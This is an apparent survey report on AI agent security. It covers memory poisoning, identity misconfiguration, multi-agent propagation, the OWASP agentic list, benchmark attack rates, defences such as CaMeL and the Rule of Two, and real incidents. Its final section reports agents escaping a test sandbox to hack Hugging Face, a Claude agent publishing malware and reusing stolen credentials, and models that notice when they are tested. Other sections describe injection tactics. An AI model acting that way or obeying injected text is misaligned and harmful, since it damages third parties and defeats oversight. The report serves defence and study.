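The study also tested four prompt-injection detectors on the hostile inputs. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attacks with a recognisable signal, such as an instruction to remember something, but only 43% of those that resembled ordinary facts or records. DataFilter caught 23% of the attacks and flagged more than half of the harmless inputs. Retraining or adapting three of the detectors for memory attacks improved two modestly and made PromptArmor slightly worse. That is unsurprising, because a sentence about a supplier's new address is hostile only if it is false, and a detector cannot tell this from the wording.

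*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested more models and defences, using 1,227 cases and ten models, including GPT-5. It compared three types of attack. The first plants a single false record, such as a wrong address for a company's server. The second splits the content over several records that look harmless separately and mislead only when the agent retrieves them together. The third plants a record, such as an instruction to copy the month-end financial report to an outside address, that has no effect until a certain task comes up. The table shows the share of cases in which the agent later produced the response the attacker wanted.

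| Defence | Single record | Split over several records | Dormant record | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 63% |
| Consistency check before saving | 5% | 23% | 28% | 20% |
| Several defences combined | 4% | 12% | 14% | 11% |

Without defences, the rates for individual models ranged from 55% to 67%. Records from tools or other agents did more damage than those from a user's own messages. PromptGuard, a detector for prompt injection, reduced the overall rate to 28%. The consistency check did better, but it examines each record as the agent saves it, when a fragment of a split attack still looks harmless. Gao and colleagues call this a structural blind spot, but that seems too strong, because the check still cut successful dormant attacks from 77% to 28%, and most people would find the instruction about the month-end report suspicious. The combined defences lowered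 accuracy on clean tasks only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8%.

The clearest trace of memory poisoning is the stored entry. If the agent's software records where each entry came from, an investigator can trace a bad one back to the fraudster's email. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains that deleting the entry may not be enough, because summaries, search indexes and saved procedures can retain its content. In one study it describes, deleting an agent's harmful procedures recovered little of its lost performance. Also deleting everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

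Thorough deletion can also erase much of an agent's memory. Lin and colleagues report on a system that erases every memory derived from a deleted source. Forgetting 1% of a conversation's messages erased 73% of the derived memories when the agent had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had summarised four messages at a time. An agent that keeps small, separate notes is therefore much easier to clean up after an attack.

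### Identity

The most convenient account for an agent to use is often its maker's. Microsoft (2026) lists using that account among ten common mistakes in agents built with Copilot Studio, its product for making agents with little or no programming. Everyone who uses an agent set up this way acts with its maker's permissions. If the head of finance built the accounts-payable agent this way, a temporary clerk could read contracts that only the head of finance may open by asking the agent about them, without any prompt injection.

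Running the agent under each user's own account prevents this, but a misled agent can then reach everything the user can open, as Copilot could in EchoLeak. A service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, can have narrower permissions, but only if programs do not share it. If the accounts-payable agent and the invoice scanner use the same account, it needs the permissions of both. And if somebody uses that account to read forty suppliers' bank details, the document store's log does not show which program was responsible.

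Attackers can also steal credentials stored in an agent. Microsoft describes people who build agents pasting a password or access key into an agent's actions while testing and leaving it there. Anyone who can view the agent's definition can copy the key and use it directly, bypassing the model and its safeguards. Nobody replaces such keys on a schedule, so a stolen one may work for years. Microsoft recommends keeping them in a separate vault and having the agent's software fetch them when needed.

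Other agents have no owner because the person responsible has left the company or no longer has an active account. These agents may keep running and accessing data with nobody to review their permissions. Agents with an owner but no users cause a similar problem, since a published agent still responds to anyone who calls it.

Microsoft uses an imaginary help-desk agent to show how these mistakes accumulate. A support employee connects the agent to an internal database through an MCP tool so that it can look up customer information. The employee then turns off authentication, assuming that only colleagues will use the agent. Anyone with the link can now reach the data, and Microsoft counts more than half of its ten mistakes in this agent. Microsoft says that it repeatedly sees such configurations in real organisations, but gives no figures.

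Most of these weaknesses are visible in an agent's settings before anyone exploits them. Microsoft publishes search queries that list agents that lack authentication, contain embedded keys or belong to owners whose accounts are disabled, as well as published agents that have been inactive for 30 days. Misuse of permitted access is harder to spot, but giving each agent its own identity at least lets investigators separate its actions from its maker's.

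### Other agents

Some systems divide work among several agents. For example, one agent might read suppliers' emails and pass summaries to another that updates supplier records. If a fraudster's email contains instructions, the summary may repeat them, and the second agent may act on them without ever seeing the email. The summary may also get less scrutiny than the email would have if the developers assumed that messages from other agents were safe.

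The damage from an attack depends partly on how the agents are connected, according to *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026). In a pipeline, each agent can inherit hostile instructions from the one before it. If a supervising agent delegates tasks, an attacker who controls the supervisor can influence all the others. Agents that share a memory can pick up a poisoned note without contact with the attacker. In a group that votes or debates, a few hostile agents can create a false consensus. Long chains of delegation also make it hard to tell who authorised an action.

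An attacker can also pose as an agent if the other agents do not check who sent a message. Checking the sender does not help, though, if the sender is genuine but under an attacker's control. In an example from Help Net Security, a research agent's output contains hidden instructions, and a financial agent that reads it makes trades nobody intended. The message came from the real research agent, so the financial agent would need separate limits on which trades it can make and when a person has to approve them.

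Hostile text can spread further if each agent that reads it passes it on. Lin and colleagues describe ComPromptMized, a demonstration in which an email made AI email assistants copy its hostile text into messages to their users' contacts, without anyone clicking anything. Greshake and colleagues had warned of this in 2023. In another experiment, a jailbreak spread from agent to agent in a simulation of up to one million agents chatting in random pairs. Both demonstrations show that this can happen, but a real company's agents have different permissions and do not talk to each other at random.

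A failure can also cascade without an attacker. If the agent that reads emails mistakes dollars for yen, the agent that updates the records may store the wrong amount, and a third may then send the supplier a complaint about overcharging. The second and third agents would have acted correctly on the information they received. To trace the complaint to the original error, an investigator would need the messages between the agents, with a record of which agent sent each one and which request started the chain.

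There is less evidence on attacks between agents than on attacks against single agents. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that tested attacks and published materials such as code or data. Most of this work concerned single agents and concentrated on prompts, memory and tools. They caution that this pattern describes the studies they selected and not necessarily the whole field.

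### The OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit community that publishes free security guidance, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP also has a separate list for LLM applications. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and technology providers contributed to the agentic list over more than a year, according to OWASP (2025). An expert board with members from NIST, the European Commission, the Alan Turing Institute and other organizations then reviewed it. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* adds that two of the company's security researchers served on the board.

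The list is based on reviewed expert judgement, so an entry's number does not show how often an attack happens or how much harm it does. Some contributors sell protection against these attacks, which gives them relevant experience but also a reason to present the risks as serious. The entries also overlap. For instance, Microsoft places its example of the changed invoice tool under both ASI02 and ASI04. The table below therefore gives only the part of an agent that each entry mainly concerns.

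| OWASP entry | What it covers | Main part concerned |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Injected instructions or poisoned content that redirect the agent's goals or plans | Context: any text the model reads |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | Harmful use of legitimate tools, for example through unsafe combinations or manipulated results | Tools and MCP servers |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Unauthorised access through inherited credentials or delegated trust | Identity |
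| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Tampering with outside agents, tools, plugins, registries or updates | Supply chain, including MCP servers |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Code that the agent writes or calls and that runs in unintended ways | Tools that run code; scripts in skills |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False or hostile content in stored information that affects later work | Memory |
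| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged, intercepted or altered messages between agents | Other agents |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault that spreads through agents, tools and workflows | Other agents and shared tools |
| ASI09 Human–agent trust exploitation | Abuse of a person's trust in the agent to obtain approvals or information | The person who uses or approves |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | Agents that drift or come under an attacker's control and act beyond their intended scope | The agent as a whole |

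## How often do attacks succeed in tests, and what do defences change?

The OWASP list does not give success rates for its ten kinds of attack. Researchers estimate these rates by attacking agents in test environments and counting the successes. In one test in September 2026, about one in a thousand attempts succeeded against the most resistant model. A company can't assume the same rate for its own agents, because the rate depends on how the test defines success, who attacks and how many times they may try.

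### What counts as a success

An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches a goal. Suppose a fraudster's email tries to make the accounts-payable agent send out bank details. One test might count a success as soon as the model searches for the details, and another only when the details leave the company. A third might also require that the agent's closing message not hint to the clerk at what happened. Each stricter definition lowers the rate without making the agent safer.

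The success rate depends just as much on whether the test counts attempts or tasks. If the fraudster tries ten emails on each of 20 tasks, and one email works on each of five tasks, the success rate is 2.5% of attempts but 25% of tasks. A good test also measures how well the agent does its ordinary work, because an agent could avoid every attack by ignoring all its mail.

Tests also differ in whether the attacker can adapt. A fixed attacker uses texts written in advance, which makes it easy to repeat the test and compare models. An adaptive attacker studies the defence, watches how the agent responds and changes the attack. Real fraudsters can adapt, so a low success rate for fixed attacks may be a poor guide to how often a determined fraudster would succeed. Baek and colleagues found that few of the studies they reviewed tested defences against adaptive attackers, and that the studies' measures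 varied so much that their results are hard to compare.

### One attempt and many

Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, that is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the probability *P* that at least one attempt succeeds is about 63%.

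| Success rate of one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A thousand attempts is a small number for an attacker who uses email. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 points out that an attacker can send one hostile message to a thousand inboxes without targeting anyone in particular.

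In practice attempts are rarely independent. Some tasks are harder to attack than others, so the formula overestimates the chance of a success. If half of an agent's tasks have a *p* of 2% and the other half are immune, the average is still 1%, but the chance of a success within 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task is 43%, not 63%. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. The formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

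An attacker who learns from failures has the opposite effect, because the fiftieth attempt is more likely to work than the first. Attempts also aren't independent when many companies run the same model. An email that works on one company's agent will probably work on others, so sending it to the thousand inboxes may produce no victims or a great many.

### Tests in 2024 and 2025

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built AgentDojo, a benchmark that many later studies use. It simulates an office workspace, a chat service, a travel agency and a bank, and gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks, such as finding an appointment in a calendar or paying a bill. Each of its 629 security cases combines one of these tasks with hostile text in something the agent reads. A program checks the state of the simulated world to see whether the attack worked, for example whether money went to the attacker's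 account. This is more reliable than asking a second model to judge.

The best agents at the time completed less than 66% of ordinary tasks even without an attack. Attacks against them succeeded in less than 25% of cases, and a detector for injected text reduced this to 8%. The detector also flagged a lot of harmless text, so the agent using it finished fewer ordinary tasks.

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published AgentDojo tests that show how much a result depends on the attacker. The institute tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers (people who attack a system in order to test it) then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the workspace tasks for practice and others for the final test. The strongest new attack succeeded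 81% of the time against the same agent, so relying on the existing attacks would have underestimated the risk by a factor of seven.

The institute also repeated its attacks, and the average success rate across five kinds of harmful action rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached almost 100%, so some of the attacks must have failed for reasons other than bad luck.

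Later in 2025, Zou, Lin and colleagues reported on a much larger test in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. The test was a public competition held that spring by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, with support from the UK AI Security Institute. Participants used direct and indirect prompt injection to attack 22 agents in 44 scenarios. Of their 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 (about 3%) led an agent to break its rules, for instance by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. But nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably more resistant, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

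A second Gray Swan competition covered only indirect injection. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports 272,000 attempts on 13 models by 464 participants. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder gives a rate of 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, about nine times as high. The two figures are compatible because the competition rate includes every failed experiment, whereas the 4.7% comes from attacks already known to be strong.

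### Results in late 2026

Gray Swan worked with the British and American institutes and several AI companies to turn attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. The version in Anthropic's system card of September 2026 has 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen. Gray Swan chose 1,804 competition attacks that worked on several models. The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within one, ten or fifteen attempts.

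| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% within fifteen attempts, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without the prompt-injection filters that Anthropic adds to its products. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have included such filters, so the comparison is probably not biased in Claude's favour.

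The 0.1% for Fable 5.1 represents five successes in 7,124 runs. In 23% of the runs, a safeguard against misuse in cybersecurity or biology had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which resisted about as well. Success also varied by kind of work. Within fifteen attempts, attacks succeeded in 4.1% of cases when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools. The accounts-payable agent also works by calling tools, but its own tools and instructions could make it easier to attack than the agents in the benchmark.

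These rates can also change when the model stays the same. In July, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 within fifteen attempts was 2.0% on an earlier version of the benchmark, according to figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). By September it was 4.8%. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, after dropping some older models that competition participants had targeted directly. Such models do worse on the benchmark because some of its attacks were made for them. A new model probably does better because nobody has yet written attacks specifically for it.

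A result of zero also needs careful interpretation. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent, with Anthropic's own software around the model, failed in all 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of about 2% would still produce no successes roughly one time in thirteen. Real attackers also look for whatever the testers missed, so the scenarios are not a random sample.

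Companies are harder to compare from their own documents. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave scores on injection benchmarks but did not show how they changed with repeated attempts, while Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute rates. OpenAI reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor did, but this is different from resisting prompt injection.

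Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the measured success rates of attacks on it will be too low.

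### What the AIRQ review measured

In June 2026 several news sites reported an 11% figure for agents already on the market that came from a scoring exercise, not an attack test. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov published the exercise as *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (2026), or AIRQ. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) said in its headline that only 11% "survive a single hostile document", and Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) also presented the figure as a pass rate.

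Neelou and colleagues chose 100 commercial and publicly available agents across ten classes, including coding agents, browser agents and workplace assistants. They picked products that define each class rather than sampling at random, so their percentages do not describe all the agents that companies use. They used public evidence to score each agent on its attack surface, its defences and the damage it could do under an attacker's control (its "blast radius").

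Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes a scoring system in which defences earn up to three points in each of five categories: input filtering, isolation, limits on actions, output filtering and monitoring. A control that the vendor merely documents can earn two points at most, and the third requires public evidence such as open code or published research. Only default settings count, so an agent gets no credit for a safeguard that the customer has to switch on. The attack surface gets a score from 1 to 10, which rises when somebody has published a successful attack on that agent, so a well-studied product can look worse than one nobody has examined.

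The two scores place each agent in one of four groups.

| Group | Attack surface | Defences (out of 15) | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortified Leaders | 5 or more | 7 or more | 11% |
| Tight Operators | below 5 | 7 or more | 33% |
| Exposed Giants | 5 or more | below 7 | 40% |
| Humble Providers | below 5 | below 7 | 16% |

The 11% are therefore the agents with strong defences and a *large* attack surface. Another 33% met the same standard for defences but missed the top group because their attack surface was smaller. If a "pass" means meeting AIRQ's threshold for adequate defences, 44% passed.

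Neelou and colleagues found that 98 of the 100 agents had all three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta, and concluded from this that "one hostile document is enough" for these agents. The trifecta makes data theft possible, but whether a hostile document succeeds also depends on the model and its safeguards. The rates Gray Swan measured suggest that most attempts against the best models fail.

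AIRQ also gives each agent an overall score, and the formula behaves oddly. With *A* for attack surface, *B* for blast radius and *D* for defences, it is

Score = *B* × (*A* × *D* / 7 + 5) / (*A* + 5)

A higher score is meant to be better, and Adversa intends its formula to reward capability. As a result, a security team that used the score alone could choose the more dangerous of two unprotected agents. For an agent with no defences (*D* = 0) and an attack surface of 5, the score is half the blast radius (*B*). Raising the blast radius from 4 to 9 lifts the score from 2 to 4.5, which moves the agent from "critical risk" to "medium risk" even though it can now do far more damage.

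The review is more useful as a survey of what vendors document. Public evidence supported only 17% of the defence credits that Neelou and colleagues awarded, so buyers have to take much of the rest on trust. Adversa AI, which led the review, sells AI security. It calls the review independent, but only in the sense that the vendors of the agents did not run it.

### Training and filters

AI companies train models to ignore injected text by using examples of it, and add filters to catch attacks that the training doesn't stop. Anthropic describes two such filters in its coding agent, Claude Code, and an attack has to get past both. One checks tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on them, and the other blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

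If each filter missed 10% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% would get past both, but the mistakes may well be related. In the accounts-payable example, an email worded like a routine request from an auditor might look harmless to the first filter, and sending records to an auditor might look harmless to the second. If the filters' mistakes overlapped like this, close to 10% of attacks could get past both.

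In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences were designed to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection, and they relied mainly on special prompts, extra training or filters. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences. Human attackers in a competition with more than 500 participants defeated all of the defences they faced.

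The attackers in this experiment had more time, more attempts and often more knowledge of the defence than a typical fraudster would. A filter that fails against them still reduces the number of incidents if it stops copied or careless attacks, much as a spam filter does. But an attack success rate near zero is weak evidence that a defence will hold if the paper tested only fixed attacks. The same caution applies to Fable 5.1's low rate on the Gray Swan benchmark, which replays recorded attacks.

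### Separating the plan from untrusted data

Some designs prevent hostile text from determining an agent's actions even if a model obeys it. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. An ordinary program gives the privileged model only a label for each result, such as "summary 1", so it can have the summary sent to someone without reading it.

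This leaves a gap. If the task is to send a document to the address mentioned in an email, hostile text can make the quarantined model return the fraudster's address instead. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called CaMeL, which closes much of this gap by tracking where every piece of data came from. With CaMeL, the accounts-payable agent would answer a supplier's question as follows.

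1. A clerk asks the agent to answer the latest email about invoice 4471. The planning model sees this request and the list of tools, but not the email.
2. It writes a short program that fetches the email, looks up the invoice, drafts an answer and sends it to the supplier.
3. An interpreter (software that carries out the program line by line) runs the plan. When it needs something from the email, it asks the quarantined model to extract it.
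4. The interpreter attaches a label to each value, recording its source and who may see it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against rules written in advance. One rule might be that a supplier's records may go only to that supplier.

An instruction in the email to look up every supplier's bank details has no effect, because the plan doesn't include that search and the email cannot add it. The hostile text could still make the quarantined model misstate the supplier's request, and the reply would then be wrong. CaMeL guarantees only that tool calls obey the rules, and somebody has to write rules that fit the business.

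The protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence, and used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task. Tasks are hardest for CaMeL when the next step depends on what a document says, as in "do whatever this email asks". An accounts-payable agent that handles the mailbox unattended has this problem with almost every message. The finance department could write fixed plans for common questions and leave the rest to clerks, but the agent would then handle less of the work.

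### Limiting what a deceived agent can reach

A company can also assume that some attacks will succeed and design its systems to limit the damage. Penligent, a security vendor, describes limiting the effects of successful manipulation as the central principle of OpenAI's March 2026 guidance. Part of this idea has an older name, least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access it needs for its task.

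Least privilege limits the damage a successful attack can do, though it does not change the attack success rate if a test counts every obeyed instruction. If the accounts-payable agent can open only the records of the supplier it is answering, a successful email attack exposes one supplier instead of forty. The finance department can verify this by reading the agent's permissions, without predicting how a model will respond to future attacks. Neelou and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow identity for each task and inspection of outgoing traffic. They think these two controls together would break most chains of attack.

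In one defence tested in the AgentDojo experiments, the model chose the tools it needed for a task before reading any untrusted text, and the program withheld all the others. This reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. The defence could not help in the 17% of cases where the tools needed for the task were also enough to carry out the attack. This would often be true of the accounts-payable agent, which needs both the document store and email to answer a supplier.

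Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, turns the idea into a limit on combinations. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent's actions require a person's approval or another reliable check. Under this rule, a clerk would have to send the accounts-payable agent's replies. The rule is broader than the lethal trifecta because its third property also covers an agent that alters or deletes records without leaking anything.

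Willison welcomed the rule but objected that two properties can be enough to cause harm. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete messages might destroy a mailbox even without access to confidential information. Memory poisoning can also undermine the limit on each session, so saved notes from untrusted sources would have to count as untrusted input.

Neelou and colleagues warn that human approval becomes less effective as users click "always allow" to avoid interruptions, and recommend that companies disable this option centrally. Under AIRQ's scoring, an agent whose approval step has such a button can earn only one of the three points for limits on actions. The clerk also needs to see the actual recipient and attachments, because a summary written by a deceived agent may leave out important details.

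## What has happened to agents in real use?

Tests measure how often an attack succeeds when somebody tries it, but they can't show how often people try or what agents do wrong by themselves. News reports tend to group three kinds of real events together as "AI incidents": attacks that harmed somebody, hostile text that researchers found but that may never have worked, and damage that agents did when nobody was attacking them.

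OWASP's round-up for early 2026 covers eight incidents. According to Claw Times, one of them is a breach of Mexican government agencies by attackers who used Claude to automate part of their work. Claude was the attackers' tool, so the case is little help in judging how well agents withstand attack.

### Attacks with victims

One case from 2025 involved a fake tool for sending email. Postmark, a company that delivers email for other firms' software, offers an MCP server that lets agents send messages. A developer published a lookalike called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages where Postmark had never published its own server. The first 15 versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, secretly added the developer's address as a blind-copy recipient of every email. The copied mail could include password resets,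 invoices and internal memos.

The security company Koi discovered the theft when its scanning software flagged a change in the package's behaviour. Koi published its report on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, so the malicious version had been available for about eight days. The developer then deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove it from computers that already had it.

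It is unclear how many people had email stolen. Koi says users downloaded the package 1,500 times a week and had built it into hundreds of workflows. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads at just over 1,643. These figures are hard to reconcile unless most of the downloads came in the last week or so. Download counts also don't show how many people were affected, because some downloads were of the earlier, harmless versions and automated systems download packages that nobody goes on to use.

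The attack did not deceive a model. If the accounts-payable agent had used this package, the model would have made a correct tool call with the supplier's address, and the package would then have added the second recipient. A log of the agent's tool calls would have looked normal. The finance department could have found the extra recipient only in a record of the mail actually sent.

Larger attacks followed in May and June 2026, when two waves of self-copying malware, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, spread through software packages. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, a summary produced in partnership with OWASP, reports that the first wave compromised more than 170 packages. Those packages had more than 518 million downloads, but that number measures their popularity, not how many people installed an infected version. OpenAI confirmed that the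 malware reached two employees' devices and that the attackers stole a limited amount of credential material. The second wave put backdoors in 32 Red Hat packages and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories.

The malware exploited the configuration files of coding agents, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, so it could keep running on developers' machines. But much of the damage would have happened without agents, since malicious packages were stealing developers' credentials long before agents existed.

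There are far fewer well-documented cases of an outsider's words alone making a company's agent hand data to a criminal. Researchers found EchoLeak before any known attacker did, and Microsoft named no victims when it reported attacks through poisoned tool descriptions. But in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for this kind of theft.

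### Hostile text on the public web

In April 2026 Google reported that it had searched for attempts at indirect prompt injection in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. Google first looked for phrases typical of injections, such as those that address any AI reading the page. Most of the matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Google then used its Gemini model to classify whether each suspicious passage fit the page's subject or seemed out of place, and people reviewed the results.

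Many of the injections were pranks, such as hidden instructions for an AI assistant to change its tone. Other website owners wanted assistants to recommend their business, add context to summaries or stay away. One tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and some instructions to delete all the files on a user's machine. It considered the deletion attempts unlikely to succeed and thought most of the people behind them were experimenting or joking.

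Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no count for either month, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If the rise was from 25 to 33, one person copying a joke onto a few pages could account for all of it.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases. It confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, a rough base rate of eight pages per million. The pages were on only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

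They then added results from two services that scan the internet for connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. The table lists their apparent purposes, and some injections appear in more than one row.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system reading the page | 8,894 | A demand for random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | A ban on using the page for training |
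| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | A request that any AI include a certain word in its reply |
| Replace the AI's task, for unclear reasons | 2,632 | An order to drop earlier instructions and do something else |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | A demand for positive reviews only |
| Steal data | 13 | A request for hidden instructions or secrets |

The first row includes 157 attempts to make an AI run a damaging command. Adding the 13 attempts at data theft gives at most 170 injections of the kinds Google called malicious. A 32% increase from 170 would be about 54 more injections, in a collection of more than a billion pages. Google searched different snapshots with different phrases, so its starting count may be several times larger or smaller, but the comparison suggests that the increase was small in absolute terms.

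In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 81% of the prompt injections on their own sites, and fewer than 2% were in comments or other user contributions. Across all the sources, about 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser does not display.

Khodayari and Acharya also tested whether such text works, in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of cases when they received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure, presumably because the structure indicated where an instruction came from, such as a hidden comment. These trials covered only summaries, so they don't measure how often an agent with an email tool would send something to an attacker.

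The security company Forcepoint also searched for injections. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and Acharya also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their injections. But this reuse could also come from people copying each other's pranks or bot traps. The most common template is a request for random numbers, which is of no obvious use to a criminal.

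Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and both studies could find only phrases that resembled known injections. A fraudster attacking the accounts-payable agent would use email, which no public archive contains. The studies therefore support only the conclusion that serious attacks on AI agents through ordinary web pages were rare in late 2025 and early 2026.

Hostile instructions can also come from a service that a company pays for. In December 2026 a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had started returning error messages containing instructions for AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the messages asked an agent to send back the user's login name and email address, the address of the project's code, and the agent's own instructions and list of tools. The developer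 found that the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, which suggests that the messages came from the company's systems.

Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent such prompts, described them as a measure against suspected automated abuse, and said it would stop returning them. The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did. The company's motive resembles that of the website owners who set traps for bots, but it asked for far more in its prompts. Restricting agents to approved sources would not have helped, because an Alibaba Cloud customer would naturally approve Alibaba Cloud.

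### Harm without an attacker

The best-documented harm caused by agents in 2026 came from AI companies' own tests. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help with the test. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

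The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion on 20 July, and made its role public on 21 July.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in its research network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that an unauthorised user had lasting access to an internal server. They took the server offline, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some of the early signs. The delay was therefore partly because staff misjudged how serious an alert was, and more alerts would not have fixed that problem.

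The agents behind the hack reported in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* were still trying to complete the test they had been given. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that it did not intend to release. The incident shows that outsiders can suffer real damage from a test, but not how often a company's ordinary agents will break into other firms.

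Other companies' tests have also gone wrong. AI Central's *The Tireless Threat* reports that Google's Gemini entered three real companies' systems during a security exercise in May 2026, because a fictional target's name matched a real company's web domain and the test environment had internet access. Google disclosed this in September. SC Media describes an evaluation in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security scanner, and the agent used credentials from it to enter a security company's infrastructure.

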